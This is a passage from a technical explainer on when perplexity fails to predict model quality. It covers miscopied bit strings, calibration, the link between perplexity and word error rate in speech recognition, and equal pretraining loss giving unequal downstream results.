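A model can rank wrong sentences above real ones with only a small increase in perplexity. Suppose we pair each real sentence with a different wrong sentence, to which a good model gives almost no probability. We then change the model so that each real sentence keeps 49% of its probability and the other 51% moves to its wrong partner. The new model gives the wrong sentence the higher probability in every pair, but its loss rises by only −ln 0.49, or 0.71 nats per sentence. For sentences of 20 words, this is 0.036 nats per word, which raises a perplexity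 of 100 to 103.6.

A difference of 0.036 nats is easy to measure in a careful comparison. OpenAI's models took more than a year to improve by that much on code before 2026. So if two models were otherwise identical, the faulty one would have measurably higher perplexity. But real models differ in many ways, and slightly better prediction of names or punctuation could offset the fault's effect on perplexity.

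A perplexity test always gives the model the correct preceding text, but a model writing a long answer has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes how the uncertainty of a model's predictions matches its loss at the start of a generated text, then grows as errors accumulate.

### A wrong copy with a perplexity close to 1

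The examples so far require someone to build a faulty model. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved that a certain kind of failure is unavoidable for a wide class of transformers when the task is to copy a string of zeros and ones exactly.

The proof rests on a theorem from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, by Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025). The theorem applies to transformers that predict each token from the earlier ones and have compact positional encoding, meaning that the numbers marking a token's position stay within fixed bounds however long the input is. According to Veličković and colleagues, most position encodings in common use meet this condition. In such a model, replacing a small enough fraction of the tokens before the last one changes the prediction only slightly.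 For every tolerance ε there is a fraction δ, independent of input length, such that if two inputs have the same length and the same last token, and differ in at most a fraction δ of their tokens, the predicted probabilities differ by at most ε.

Suppose a model correctly copies strings of zeros of any length and gives each correct bit a probability of at least c, which is above 1/2. In a long enough string, changing one zero to a one alters less than a fraction δ of the input, so the model's predictions barely change. With greedy decoding, which always outputs the most probable token, the model still writes only zeros and so copies the changed string incorrectly.

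The error hardly affects the perplexity, because the loss from one wrong bit is divided by the length of the string. If c = 0.999 and, for simplicity, the predictions do not change at all, each correct bit has a loss of 0.001 and the changed bit has a loss of 6.9. The log-perplexity is then 0.070 for a string of 100 bits, 0.0079 for 1,000 bits and 0.0017 for 10,000 bits. In general, for long enough strings, the log-perplexity on these miscopied strings is at most −ln c plus an arbitrarily small amount. If the model copies the original string with complete certainty, the log-perplexity tends to zero.

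The result covers any infinite string that the model copies reliably at every length, not just zeros. It also assumes, among other things, greedy decoding and computed probabilities that never reach exactly zero. With random sampling, the chance that the model outputs anything other than the original N-bit string is at most N × (1 − c + ε), so the conclusion holds only while that product is small.

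The theorem does not specify how long the string has to be, so it could be irrelevant in practice, but experiments suggest that the effect appears at ordinary lengths. Pasten and colleagues gave several language models a sequence of 190 zeros and 100 altered versions of it. Changing one symbol never changed any model's next prediction. Changes near the end had the most effect. Veličković and colleagues used a small transformer and Gemma 3 4B, a general language model from Google, to compare a string of zeros with a string of zeros ending in a single 1. As the strings got longer, the two log-perplexities converged and the probability of a correct copy of the altered string collapsed. The results for Gemma were noisy, partly because it sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

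A model that gets 999 of 1,000 bits right should arguably get a good average score. Its low perplexity misleads only if the task requires every bit to be right, as with a password or a line of code. Veličković and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends mainly on averaging, and that LongPPL, a variant that averages over fewer tokens, might not have the problem.

### Accuracy against confidence

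Their second argument does not involve averaging over a long text. Suppose a model makes a series of choices between two options and always gives the option it chooses the same probability c, its confidence. If a is its accuracy, its log-perplexity is:

log-perplexity = −a × ln c − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

Here are two such models:

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss when right | Loss when wrong | Average loss | Perplexity |
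|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.999 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.346 | 1.41 |
| B | 90% | 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.30 | 0.325 | 1.38 |

Model A makes half as many errors as model B, but B has the better perplexity. Nearly all of A's loss comes from the 5% of choices it gets wrong, since each of these errors adds three times as much loss as one of B's.

An iso-perplexity curve connects all the combinations of accuracy and confidence that have the same perplexity. To match a log-perplexity of L, a model with confidence c needs this accuracy:

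accuracy needed = [L + ln(1 − c)] / [ln(1 − c) − ln c]

On the curve through model B, a confidence of 0.95 requires 90.7% accuracy, 0.99 requires 93.1% and 0.999 requires 95.3%. Model A's accuracy of 95% is just below the last of these. The required accuracy approaches 100% as confidence approaches 1, because a single error made with complete certainty has an infinite loss.

Too little confidence can mislead in the opposite way. A model that is right 90% of the time with a confidence of only 0.6 has a perplexity of 1.74. A second model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.65. Anyone selecting by perplexity would choose the second model, which makes twice as many errors.

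Perplexity penalises a real fault in model A, whose probabilities imply one error in 1,000 choices when it actually makes one in 20. A user who relied on those probabilities, for example to decide which answers to check, could be better off with model B. Statisticians separate this fault, called calibration error, from refinement error, the loss that would remain after correcting the probabilities. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) traces the history of this split, which applies to the logarithmic loss and to other measures of probability forecasts. Of model A's loss of 0.346, about 0.199 comes from refinement and 0.148 from calibration (the parts are rounded). Model B's confidence equals its accuracy, so its whole loss of 0.325 comes from refinement.

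Lowering A's confidence to 0.95 would remove the calibration error and reduce its perplexity to 1.22, well below B's, without changing any of its choices. Developers can make this kind of correction by adjusting a single setting, the temperature, which also features in the speech recognition experiments. Comparing models after correcting each one's confidence would therefore be fairer, at least when the application uses only their choices.

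Real models do not have the same confidence in every choice, so Veličković and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained a transformer to determine whether a string of up to 16 bits contained an odd number of ones, saving a copy every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, lower perplexity went closely with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, so copies with lower perplexity tended to be less accurate. The most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities and was among the most confident. The experiment used one small model and an artificial task that is known to be difficult for transformers at new lengths, but it suggests that perplexity is a less reliable guide when the test data differ from the training data.

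### Perplexity as a score for generated text

Some researchers use a separate language model to score the text a model generates, taking low perplexity as a sign of fluent writing. This rewards repetition. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) scored 2,786 Wikipedia texts with GPT-2 in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*. Repeating the last ten tokens of each text twelve times cut the average perplexity from 412 to 4.8. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared ways of making models write about a given topic in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. One model with low fluency wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. Perplexity had a rank correlation of zero with fluency as judged by a large language model, while the share of different words in the text had a correlation of 0.81.

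When the text comes from the generator, the entropy in the KL formula is the generator's own, so a model can lower its perplexity by producing less varied text. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) show in *Generative Frontiers* that if the KL divergence stays the same, reducing the entropy by δ nats per token divides the perplexity by e^δ. A generator that always outputs the scoring model's most probable text gets the best possible score. Franca and Tong wrote a program that repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in order. Its output had a perplexity of 19.6 under GPT-2, slightly better than the 20.7 for text from a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters. None of this applies directly to perplexity on held-out human text, where the entropy is fixed, and Macocco and colleagues think that perplexity may still be suitable for comparing models.

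## Perplexity against word error rate in speech recognition

Speech recognition offers the longest record of experiments on whether lower perplexity leads to better results. A researcher can swap one language model for another, keep the acoustic model and the recordings the same, and count the errors again. Chin-Hui Lee and I-Fan Chen did this with sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* that contained only the 5,000 commonest words. Language Log published their results:

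| Language model | Perplexity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3-gram | 58 | 5.1% |
| 2-gram | 110 | 7.4% |
| 1-gram | 742 | 32.8% |
| None | 4,987 | 69.2% |

Perplexity puts all four rows in the same order as word error rate. Going from the 2-gram to the 3-gram model cut perplexity by 47% and errors by 31%. In the last row the recogniser treated every word as equally likely, so the perplexity is close to the size of the vocabulary. But this is an easy test, because each model is so much better than the one below it.

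The order holds only within one task. *Performance vs. Perplexity* lists conversational speech with a perplexity of 100 to 150 and a WER of 30%, and newspaper text read aloud with a higher perplexity, 200 to 250, but half the WER. The same page gives the formula WER ≈ −12.37 + 6.48 × log₂(perplexity), which William Fisher of the US standards institute NIST proposed in 2000. At a perplexity of 125, the formula gives 33%, close to the listed rate for conversation. At 225 it gives 38%, more than twice the listed rate for newspaper text. Casual speech is harder to make out, and perplexity doesn't take the sound into account.

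### Lower perplexity without fewer errors

Researchers who compared more similar models found a weaker link between perplexity and word error rate. In 1997 Iyer, Ostendorf and Meteer reported reductions in perplexity that did not reduce word error rate. Clarkson and Robinson (1999), in *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures*, wrote that the correlation was "not as strong as was once thought". Ito, Kohda and Ostendorf (1999), in *A New Metric for Stochastic Language Model Evaluation*, wrote that the correlation was good for simple n-gram models on tasks like the *Wall Street Journal* one, but poor for more complicated models.

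Some cuts in perplexity may have disappointed researchers because they expected too large a drop in word error rate (WER). *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* argues that WER follows entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, rather than perplexity. The argument uses a thought experiment in which a developer adds part of the test text to the training text. A model that has memorised x% of the test text loses roughly x% of its entropy, and the recogniser should make roughly x% fewer errors. Cutting perplexity from 100 to 80, a 20% reduction, lowers entropy only from 6.64 to 6.32 bits, or 4.8%. A recogniser with a WER of 10% would then improve to about 9.5%, and a small test might not show the difference.

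*A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* says that it makes this claim "with little evidence". Its experiments covered such a narrow range of perplexities that entropy and perplexity correlated equally well with the errors. It also acknowledges that many researchers had found no correlation between entropy and word error rate.

### The power law

In 2002 Dietrich Klakow and Jochen Peters published a systematic study of the question, *Testing the correlation of word error rate and perplexity*. They found that the points lie close to a straight line if both quantities are on logarithmic scales:

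ln WER = a × ln PPL + b, or equivalently WER = e^b × PPL^a

The slope a describes how strongly WER depends on perplexity, and b depends on the recogniser and the recordings. If a new language model lowers perplexity by a fraction r, WER is multiplied by (1 − r)^a. If a is 0.5, for example, WER grows as the square root of perplexity, so a 20% cut in perplexity lowers WER by 10.6%. All such reductions are relative, so a WER of 10% would fall to 8.9%.

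This agrees with a 1995 rule of thumb that a 10% cut in perplexity gives 5% fewer errors, which corresponds to a slope of 0.49.

Klakow and Peters wrote before neural language models were widely used, and it was not obvious that the law would extend to these models, because a neural network can make quite different mistakes from an n-gram model with the same perplexity. In *From Feedforward to Recurrent LSTM Neural Networks for Language Modeling*, Sundermeyer, Ney and Schlüter (2015) compared n-gram models with three kinds of neural network on two large-vocabulary tasks and found a strong correlation between perplexity and word error rate, regardless of model type.

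The lecture slides *Automatic Speech Recognition based on Neural Networks* (Schlüter, 2016) give figures from the same group at RWTH Aachen University. The task was Quaero, a collection of English broadcast news and conversations. The group averaged the predictions of each neural network with those of an n-gram model trained on 3.1 billion words:

| Language model | Perplexity | Word error rate |
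|---|---|---|
| n-gram alone | 131.2 | 12.4% |
| + feedforward network, one layer | 112.5 | 11.5% |
| + feedforward network, two layers | 110.2 | 11.3% |
| + recurrent network | 108.1 | 11.1% |
| + LSTM, one layer | 96.7 | 10.8% |
| + LSTM, two layers | 92.0 | 10.4% |

Perplexity and word error rate give the same order for all 15 pairs, including those among the three networks with perplexities between 108 and 113. The slope between the first and last rows is 0.50. Schlüter describes the general pattern as between a cube root and a square root, or a slope between 0.33 and 0.5.

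*Advancing Neural Language Modeling in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Irie, 2020) extended the Quaero comparison to 39 models, with perplexities from about 100 to well over 1,000. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.39, so a 10% cut in perplexity corresponded to 4% fewer errors. On the "clean" development set of LibriSpeech, a large audiobook collection, the slope was 0.40. The two slopes agree well despite the different kinds of speech, though the Aachen group did all of these neural experiments.

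Perplexity and WER can rank two models differently when the differences between them are very small. One of Irie's tables reports eight language models on the Quaero development set, several of them with an extra input that records which words have occurred earlier. Perplexity puts 26 of the 28 pairs in the right order, one pair is a tie, and one is reversed. In the reversed pair, a network with a perplexity of 111.4 had a WER of 13.2%, and one with a perplexity of 113.8 had a WER of 13.1%. The power law predicts a difference of 0.1 points in the opposite direction. On a test of 39,000 words, 0.1 points is about 39 errors, so chance could easily produce the reversal.

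Irie attaches two conditions to the law. The first concerns pruning: a recogniser cannot score every possible sentence, so it discards unpromising candidates early. A better language model cannot recover the correct sentence once it has been discarded. The second is that the models must work under comparable conditions. Some language models use the preceding sentences as context, and Irie found that a single line typically does not fit both these models and models limited to one sentence. One reason is that the recogniser usually prunes more aggressively when the context is long. Another is that the benefit of the extra context may vary with the position in the sentence.

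#### Errors at individual words

The relation also appears within a single transcript. Irie took the log-probability that one language model gave to each word of the correct text, averaged it with those of the two neighbouring words, and recorded whether the recogniser had made an error there. Irie then sorted the words by this local perplexity and divided them into groups of about 2,000. WER rose steadily with local perplexity across the groups, with a slope of 0.20 on Quaero and 0.25 on TED-LIUM 2, a collection of recorded talks. On the Quaero line, WER is about 6% at a local perplexity of 10 and about 15% at 1,000.

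Speech recognition errors are more common where the language model assigns the text low probability, but this is limited evidence about which of two models to choose. Rare words such as foreign names may be hard both to predict and to hear, in which case a model that predicted them better would not remove all the errors.

#### A limit from theory

Nobody has derived the power law from first principles. *Classification Error Bound for Low Bayes Error Conditions in Machine Learning* (2025) gets part of the way, by assuming a perfect acoustic model so that only the language model can cause errors. It then proves approximately that

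log PPL ≥ k × WER + constant

where k is a positive number. Errors are counted position by position, which gives at least as many as the usual WER if the transcript is no longer than the correct text.

The inequality gives only an upper bound on the error rate. This bound falls as perplexity falls, but it does not rule out a model with high perplexity that makes few errors. Explaining the straight line in the experiments would also require a lower bound, which, according to the paper, would need further assumptions about the true distribution and the model.

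### A bend in the line

Most of the recognisers in these studies kept the acoustic model and the language model separate. Many current systems are end-to-end, meaning that a single neural network, trained on recordings and their transcripts, turns sound into text. These systems can work without a separate language model, and developers often leave it out because the system is then simpler and faster. A separate language model added to an end-to-end system is called an external language model.

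Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate*, tested whether the power law still holds for such systems. The team works at RWTH Aachen and the speech company AppTek, and includes Ney and Schlüter from the 2015 study. They used two collections of speech:

| | LibriSpeech | AppTek Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Type of speech | audiobooks, read aloud | spontaneous, including call centres |
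| Recordings | 960 hours | about 12,000 hours |
| Words in the transcripts | 10 million | 120 million |
| Words of extra text for the language model | 800 million | 700 million |

The main recognisers use connectionist temporal classification (CTC). For each short slice of sound, or frame, a CTC network assigns a probability to every subword token and to a "blank" that stands for no new token. Merging repeated tokens and then removing the blanks gives the text. The LibriSpeech network has 406 million parameters and the Spanish one has 438 million.

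For LibriSpeech, the team trained transformers with between 2 and 96 layers as external language models. For Spanish, they used transformers, LSTMs and n-gram models. Within each task, all the models shared one vocabulary of 10,000 subword tokens, so their perplexities are comparable. The team tuned each language model's weight separately on development data. They also checked that search errors were too rare to hide the language model's effect.

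Lower perplexity again went with fewer errors, but one straight line no longer fitted. Zeineldeen and colleagues fitted two lines to each plot, one for models with low perplexity and one for the rest. From the slopes one can calculate how many errors a 20% cut in perplexity removes:

| Test set | Range of perplexity | Slope | Errors removed by a 20% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech dev-other | below 50 | 0.267 | 5.8% |
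| LibriSpeech dev-other | above 50 | 0.092 | 2.0% |
| LibriSpeech test-other | below 50 | 0.246 | 5.3% |
| LibriSpeech test-other | above 50 | 0.103 | 2.3% |
| Spanish | below 450 | 0.046 | 1.0% |
| Spanish | above 450 | 0.014 | 0.3% |

The "other" sets are the more difficult LibriSpeech recordings. At a WER of about 4%, a 5.8% relative reduction is 0.23 percentage points. On the Spanish line, WER is about 9.4% at a perplexity of 450 and 9.1% at 225, so halving the perplexity lowers WER by only 0.3 points. The team chose the split points after seeing where the plots bent, and a smooth curve might fit just as well as two lines.

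Even the steepest of these slopes is lower than the 0.39 and 0.40 that Irie found for older systems. Irie's perplexities are per word and these are per subword token, and converting them to the same unit widens the gap. The best LibriSpeech transformer has a perplexity of 34.1 per token and 54.5 per word. The logarithm of the second is 1.13 times that of the first, so a slope of 0.267 per token corresponds to about 0.24 per word. At that slope, a 20% cut in word perplexity would remove 5.1% of the errors, compared with 8.5% at Irie's slope for LibriSpeech. Irie used the easier recordings, which may account for some of the difference.

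Part of the flattening follows from how developers tune a recogniser. They choose the weight C of the external language model to minimise errors on development data, and they can set it to zero. The tuned system should therefore do no worse on those data than the recogniser alone, however bad the language model is. In the *Wall Street Journal* experiment, the recogniser alone had a WER of 69.2%, far above the results with any language model. On LibriSpeech dev-other, the recogniser alone has a WER of 5.02%, and the best transformer lowers this only to 3.75%. The WERs with all the external models have to fall within that narrow range, so the line must flatten as perplexity rises.

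### The language model inside the recogniser

An end-to-end recogniser does well without an external language model partly because it has learned one from its training transcripts. This is easiest to see in an attention-based encoder-decoder, another common design. An encoder network processes the sound, and a decoder network outputs the text one token at a time, using both the sound and the tokens it has already produced. The decoder can learn that "of" often follows "because", as an ordinary language model does. Researchers call this ability the internal language model.

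Adding an external language model to such a system counts the language twice. The decoder estimates the probability of the words W given the sound A, and by Bayes' rule

P(W | A) = P(A | W) × P(W) / P(A)

where P(W) reflects the wording of the training transcripts. To use a better estimate of P(W), one should first divide out the old one. Zeineldeen and colleagues do this with a small LSTM that approximates the internal language model:

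total score = log P(W | A) + C × log P_external(W) − D × log P_internal(W)

The weight D, like C, is tuned on development data. Setting D to zero leaves the internal model in place.

They tested an encoder-decoder with 130 million parameters on LibriSpeech dev-other, with and without subtracting its internal language model. Without the subtraction, the slope was 0.200 for perplexities below 100 and 0.011 above. The subtraction raised the lower slope to 0.294 but left the upper one near zero, at 0.007. For a language model with a perplexity of 50, the fitted lines give a WER of 4.5% without the subtraction and 4.2% with it. Cutting that perplexity by 20% removes 4.4% of the errors without the subtraction and 6.3% with it.

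The internal language model had a perplexity of 110, close to the point where the line bends. Zeineldeen and colleagues think an external model worse than the internal one adds little because the internal model dominates the predictions. This explanation is plausible, but only one recogniser has shown the match between the internal model's perplexity and the bend. Training others with better or worse internal models could test it.

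The amount of transcribed speech probably matters for the same reason. LibriSpeech has 80 times as much extra text as transcript, while the Spanish task has only about six times as much. The Spanish recogniser has already learned from 120 million words of transcript, so an external language model can add less. Zeineldeen and colleagues call this one likely reason for the low Spanish slopes. The two tasks also differ in language, speaking style and range of perplexities, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the ratio.

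#### How much sound the recogniser uses

The team did isolate one factor, the length of sound that the recogniser can use for each prediction. They trained versions of the LibriSpeech CTC system that see only a fixed window of sound, and ran each with and without the best transformer. The results are averages over dev-other and test-other:

| Window | WER without the language model | WER with it | Errors removed |
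|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | 40.83% | 18.05% | 55.8% |
| Whole recording | 5.00% | 3.88% | 22.2% |

The language model removes a smaller share of the errors as the window gets longer: 50.8% with a window of 0.6 seconds, 47.7% with 1.2 seconds, 31.8% with 4.8 seconds, and about 24% with 9.6 seconds or more.

A window of 0.3 seconds holds little more than a syllable or a short word, so the recogniser has less sound from which to tell similar words apart and cannot learn which words tend to follow one another. The external language model partly makes up for both losses. The experiment measured the benefit of one language model rather than how word error rate changes with perplexity across many, but it suggests why perplexity was a stronger predictor for older systems, which relied more on the language model.

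### Changing perplexity through the temperature

All the slopes so far come from comparing different language models. A model with lower perplexity usually has more layers, uses more context or was trained on more text, and any of these could reduce errors in ways that perplexity does not measure. One can isolate the effect of perplexity by changing it in a single model while keeping the layers, context and training text the same.

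Zeineldeen and colleagues did this with the softmax temperature, the setting that makes a model's predictions more or less confident. A temperature T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. For each value they tuned the recogniser's weights again:

| Temperature | Perplexity, dev-other | WER, dev-other | WER, test-other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 135.1 | 3.81% | 4.14% |
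| 0.70 | 51.2 | 3.79% | 4.09% |
| 0.85 | 37.9 | 3.81% | 4.05% |
| 1.00 | 34.1 | 3.75% | 4.02% |
| 1.20 | 35.9 | 3.71% | 4.06% |
| 1.50 | 49.2 | 3.86% | 4.10% |
| 2.00 | 100.2 | 3.87% | 4.05% |

On dev-other, perplexity varied by a factor of four while the WER stayed between 3.71% and 3.87%. On test-other, the perplexities were almost the same and the WER changed just as little. The line fitted across different language models gives a WER of about 4.8% at a perplexity of 135, but the same transformer, adjusted to that perplexity, reached 3.81%. The lowest WER on dev-other came at a temperature of 1.2 rather than 1, but this did not happen on test-other, so it is probably chance.

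A short calculation explains why the errors hardly change. Let p(w | h) be the original probability of token w after the preceding text h. At temperature T it becomes

p_T(w | h) = p(w | h)^(1/T) / Z(h)

where Z(h) is the sum of p(v | h)^(1/T) over every token v in the vocabulary, and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and adding up over a whole candidate transcript W gives

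log P_T(W) = (1/T) × log P(W) − Σ log Z(h)

Now let R(W) be the part of the recogniser's score that does not come from the external language model. If the old weight was C, and tuning sets the new one to T × C, the total score becomes

R(W) + T × C × log P_T(W) = R(W) + C × log P(W) − T × C × Σ log Z(h)

The first two terms on the right are the old score, and the last term is new. If Z(h) were the same at every step, the new term would depend only on the number of tokens, so it could not change the choice between candidates of equal length.

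For example, the language scores for the earlier pair of sound-alikes were −20 for the correct sentence and −26 for the wrong one. At a weight of 12, this difference favors the correct sentence by 72 units, while the acoustic model favors the wrong one by 20. A temperature of 2 halves the language scores to −10 and −13. Suppose that log Z(h) is 2.2 at each of the five words, which subtracts another 11 from each score. The new scores are −21 and −24, and the perplexity of the correct sentence has risen from 54.6 to 66.7. The difference has shrunk from 6 to 3, but doubling the weight to 24 restores the 72-unit advantage, so the correct sentence wins by the same margin as before.

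In practice Z(h) varies. When T is above 1, Z(h) is larger where the model is unsure of the next token, so the last term penalizes candidates that pass through many uncertain points. Candidates also differ in length, and the scoring formula for the CTC system has no separate length penalty to compensate. These two effects may account for the small changes in the table. The cancellation also requires retuning the weight. With the old weight of 12, the margin in the example would fall from 52 units to 16, and closer pairs would be ranked incorrectly.

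### Large language models and the end of a sentence

The team also used Qwen2, a family of general-purpose large language models from Alibaba, as external language models for the LibriSpeech CTC system. Qwen2 has its own tokeniser, so they compared perplexities per word:

| External language model | Perplexity per word | WER, dev-other |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.02% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 355.5 | 4.42% |
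| Qwen2-0.5B, newline as end mark | 167.4 | 4.42% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 250.6 | 4.29% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, newline as end mark | 122.4 | 4.29% |
| Transformer trained on LibriSpeech text | 54.5 | 3.75% |

The perplexity includes the probability the model gives to the sentence ending after its last word. When the team used a newline as the end mark instead of the model's usual one, perplexity fell by more than half and the WER did not change.

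One prediction per sentence can have this much influence because its loss has no upper limit. Replacing the usual end mark with a newline lowered Qwen2-0.5B's average loss by 0.75 nats. In a sentence of 19 words and an end mark, that adds up to 15 nats, all from the end mark, so the model assigned a newline more than three million times the probability of the usual mark. A likely reason is that in pretraining text the usual mark comes at the end of whole documents, whereas a newline can follow any sentence. The recogniser adds an end mark to every candidate, so if the mark is about equally improbable after each of them, it lowers all their scores by about the same amount.

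Perplexity ranks the two Qwen2 models correctly when both are scored with the same convention, but mixing the conventions can reverse the order. The 0.5B model has a perplexity of 167.4 when scored with a newline, lower than the 1.5B model's 250.6 when scored in the usual way, even though the 1.5B model makes fewer errors.

The base Qwen2 models were also more useful than their perplexities suggest. Without any training on LibriSpeech text, they removed 12% to 15% of the recogniser's errors. One had a word perplexity of 250.6, or roughly 131 on the per-token scale of the other LibriSpeech models. At that perplexity the fitted line gives a WER of about 4.8%, but the actual WER was 4.29%. The end mark explains some of the gap, since with the newline the converted perplexity is about 70 and the line gives 4.5%. Unfamiliar formatting may explain more, because a model trained on text with capitals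 and punctuation would give a low probability to transcripts without them, whether they are right or wrong.

### Changes that affect every candidate alike

A recogniser chooses between two transcripts W₁ and W₂ by the difference between their scores. The external language model contributes C × [log P(W₁) − log P(W₂)] to that difference, where C is the model's weight. Perplexity depends only on log P of the correct transcript. If the end mark lowers every candidate's log probability by 15 nats, perplexity rises but the candidates stay in the same order, because the difference between them is unchanged. Changing the model's temperature also changes perplexity, but it mostly rescales the difference, so retuning C can keep the order the same.

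More layers, longer context and more training text do change how a model ranks candidate sentences. Compared with a 2-gram model, a 3-gram model gives a higher probability to many correct sentences and a lower probability to many wrong sentences that sound the same. Perplexity and word error rate correlate across Irie's 39 models because ordinary improvements usually do both. The correlation supports using perplexity to choose between, say, a 12-layer and a 24-layer transformer with the same vocabulary, training text and recogniser, but not inferring fewer errors from a fall in perplexity caused by a new end mark or a different temperature.

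Two language models with similar perplexities can also give different word error rates because of how the recogniser uses them. Zeineldeen and colleagues trained the Qwen2 models further on LibriSpeech text, which brought their word perplexities close to that of the standard transformer. The models that kept their own vocabulary still made more errors than the transformer. Their tokens did not match the recogniser's, so the search could add their scores only once every ten frames. When the team gave the models the recogniser's vocabulary before the extra training, the search could use their scores at every new token. The 0.5B model then had a WER of 3.76%, almost the same as the transformer's 3.75%, and the 1.5B model had the lowest of all, 3.65%.

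## Training and compression experiments in which equal loss gives unequal results

A speech recogniser uses a language model's probabilities as they are, but developers of large language models usually change the base model before putting it to use. They fine-tune it, training it further on examples of a task or of good answers to requests, and often compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Two base models with the same pretraining loss can differ in ability after these changes, and sometimes the model with the higher loss does better.

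### Deep models and wide models

In *Scale Efficiently*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) pretrained more than 200 transformers with 5 million to 30 billion parameters. The models learned to fill in missing stretches of web text, so their losses are not comparable with those of models that predict the next token. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 17 language tasks, including SuperGLUE, a set of reading and reasoning tests.

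Pretraining loss depended mostly on the number of parameters. The SuperGLUE score also depended on the model's shape, especially its number of layers:

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining loss | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| XXL | 11.3 billion | 1.430 | 79.20 |
| XL | 2.9 billion | 1.487 | 77.99 |
| XL with 32 layers | 3.8 billion | 1.500 | 79.87 |
| Large with 36 layers | 1.1 billion | 1.564 | 79.34 |

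The standard XL and XXL models have 24 layers. XXL has the lowest loss, but both deeper models outperform it with far fewer parameters.

These four models come from a list of 14, which makes 91 pairs. Pretraining loss puts 79 pairs in the same order as SuperGLUE, reverses 11 and ties one. The losses differ by less than 0.15 in all 11 reversed pairs and in 20 of the correctly ordered ones, so loss is wrong for about a third of these close pairs. It is right for all 59 pairs with larger differences. Tay and colleagues accept that a tiny model is unlikely to beat a very large one, but argue that in practice developers choose between models of similar size.

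The reversals are also small, with none exceeding 1.9 points, while scores across the list range from 62.9 to 79.9. Some may be due to chance, since two nearly identical models, with 20 and 22 layers, have the same loss but differ by 1.2 points. The list also favours reversals, because the team compiled it to show deep models that match or beat larger standard ones.

### Three ways to reach the same loss

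When models differ in shape, it is hard to tell what besides loss affects the results. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, compared models of the same general design on artificial text. They generated it with a random grammar, a hidden Markov model (a process that moves between unseen states and outputs a token at each step) and OPT, an existing language model. Because they knew the true probability of every token, they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models until their loss almost reached it.

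The models learned to predict one hidden token in each sentence. Most of the tests used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal representation of a sentence as input and learns a new task while the model stays fixed. On the grammar text, for example, the probe had to identify the grammatical category at a certain position in the sentence's structure.

They produced models with almost equal loss and unequal results in three ways:

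- **Training for longer.** Accuracy on the new tasks kept rising after the pretraining loss had stopped falling. The gain was 1.6 points on one grammar task and 4.0 points on a task with the hidden Markov text.
- **Using a larger model.** Among models with nearly the same loss, the larger ones scored up to 6.9 points higher on the grammar text, 4.5 on the hidden Markov text and 2.0 on the OPT text.
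- **Changing the training algorithm.** The team added a second training objective, designed to make the representations less useful without changing the loss.

The third method gives the clearest comparison, since both transformers have 235 million parameters:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Grammar task A | Grammar task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the harmful objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
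| Lookup table of true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The two transformers differ by 6.8 points on task A, far more than the 0.3 and 0.6 points of variation between repeated runs. The lookup table, a hypothetical model whose internal representation is the list of correct probabilities, has the lowest possible loss but the worst results.

These models' predictions are all close to the true probabilities, so a speech recogniser could use any of them with much the same result. The models differ in how easily a classifier can extract other information from their internal representations. This is a different failure from the one in the sound-alike example, where two models had equal perplexity but gave the wrong sentence very different probabilities.

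### Flat and sharp minima

Liu and colleagues explain the differences by the shape of the loss surface, which is the loss as a function of all the model's weights. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. At a sharp one, they raise it a lot. The usual measure is the trace of the Hessian, Tr(H), which adds up the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. If one adds random noise with a small variance λ² to every weight of a model at a minimum, then approximately

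average rise in loss = ½ × λ² × Tr(H)

On a third grammar task, the ordinary transformer had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the one trained with the harmful objective had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. The same small amount of noise would therefore raise the second model's loss 2.4 times as much. Among models of different sizes, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

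Ordinary training tends to find flat minima because it calculates each update from a small random batch of text. Even a perfect model of language has a loss above zero, so these updates stay noisy after the loss has stopped falling. Liu and colleagues proved that, at a minimum, the variance of this noise matches the curvature of the loss surface. The noise is therefore strongest in the directions where the surface curves most, and it moves the weights towards flatter minima with the same loss. The proof assumes very small updates and a connected set of minima. A large model can reproduce any smaller one, so its flattest minimum should be at least as flat as the smaller model's.

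It is less clear why flatness should help with new tasks. The paper proves a link only for a toy language of matching brackets, where the flattest model counts brackets and other models with perfect loss rely on random features. Outside that language, the evidence is a correlation, and reaching the lowest possible loss on real text would take too much computation.

### Longer pretraining and worse fine-tuning

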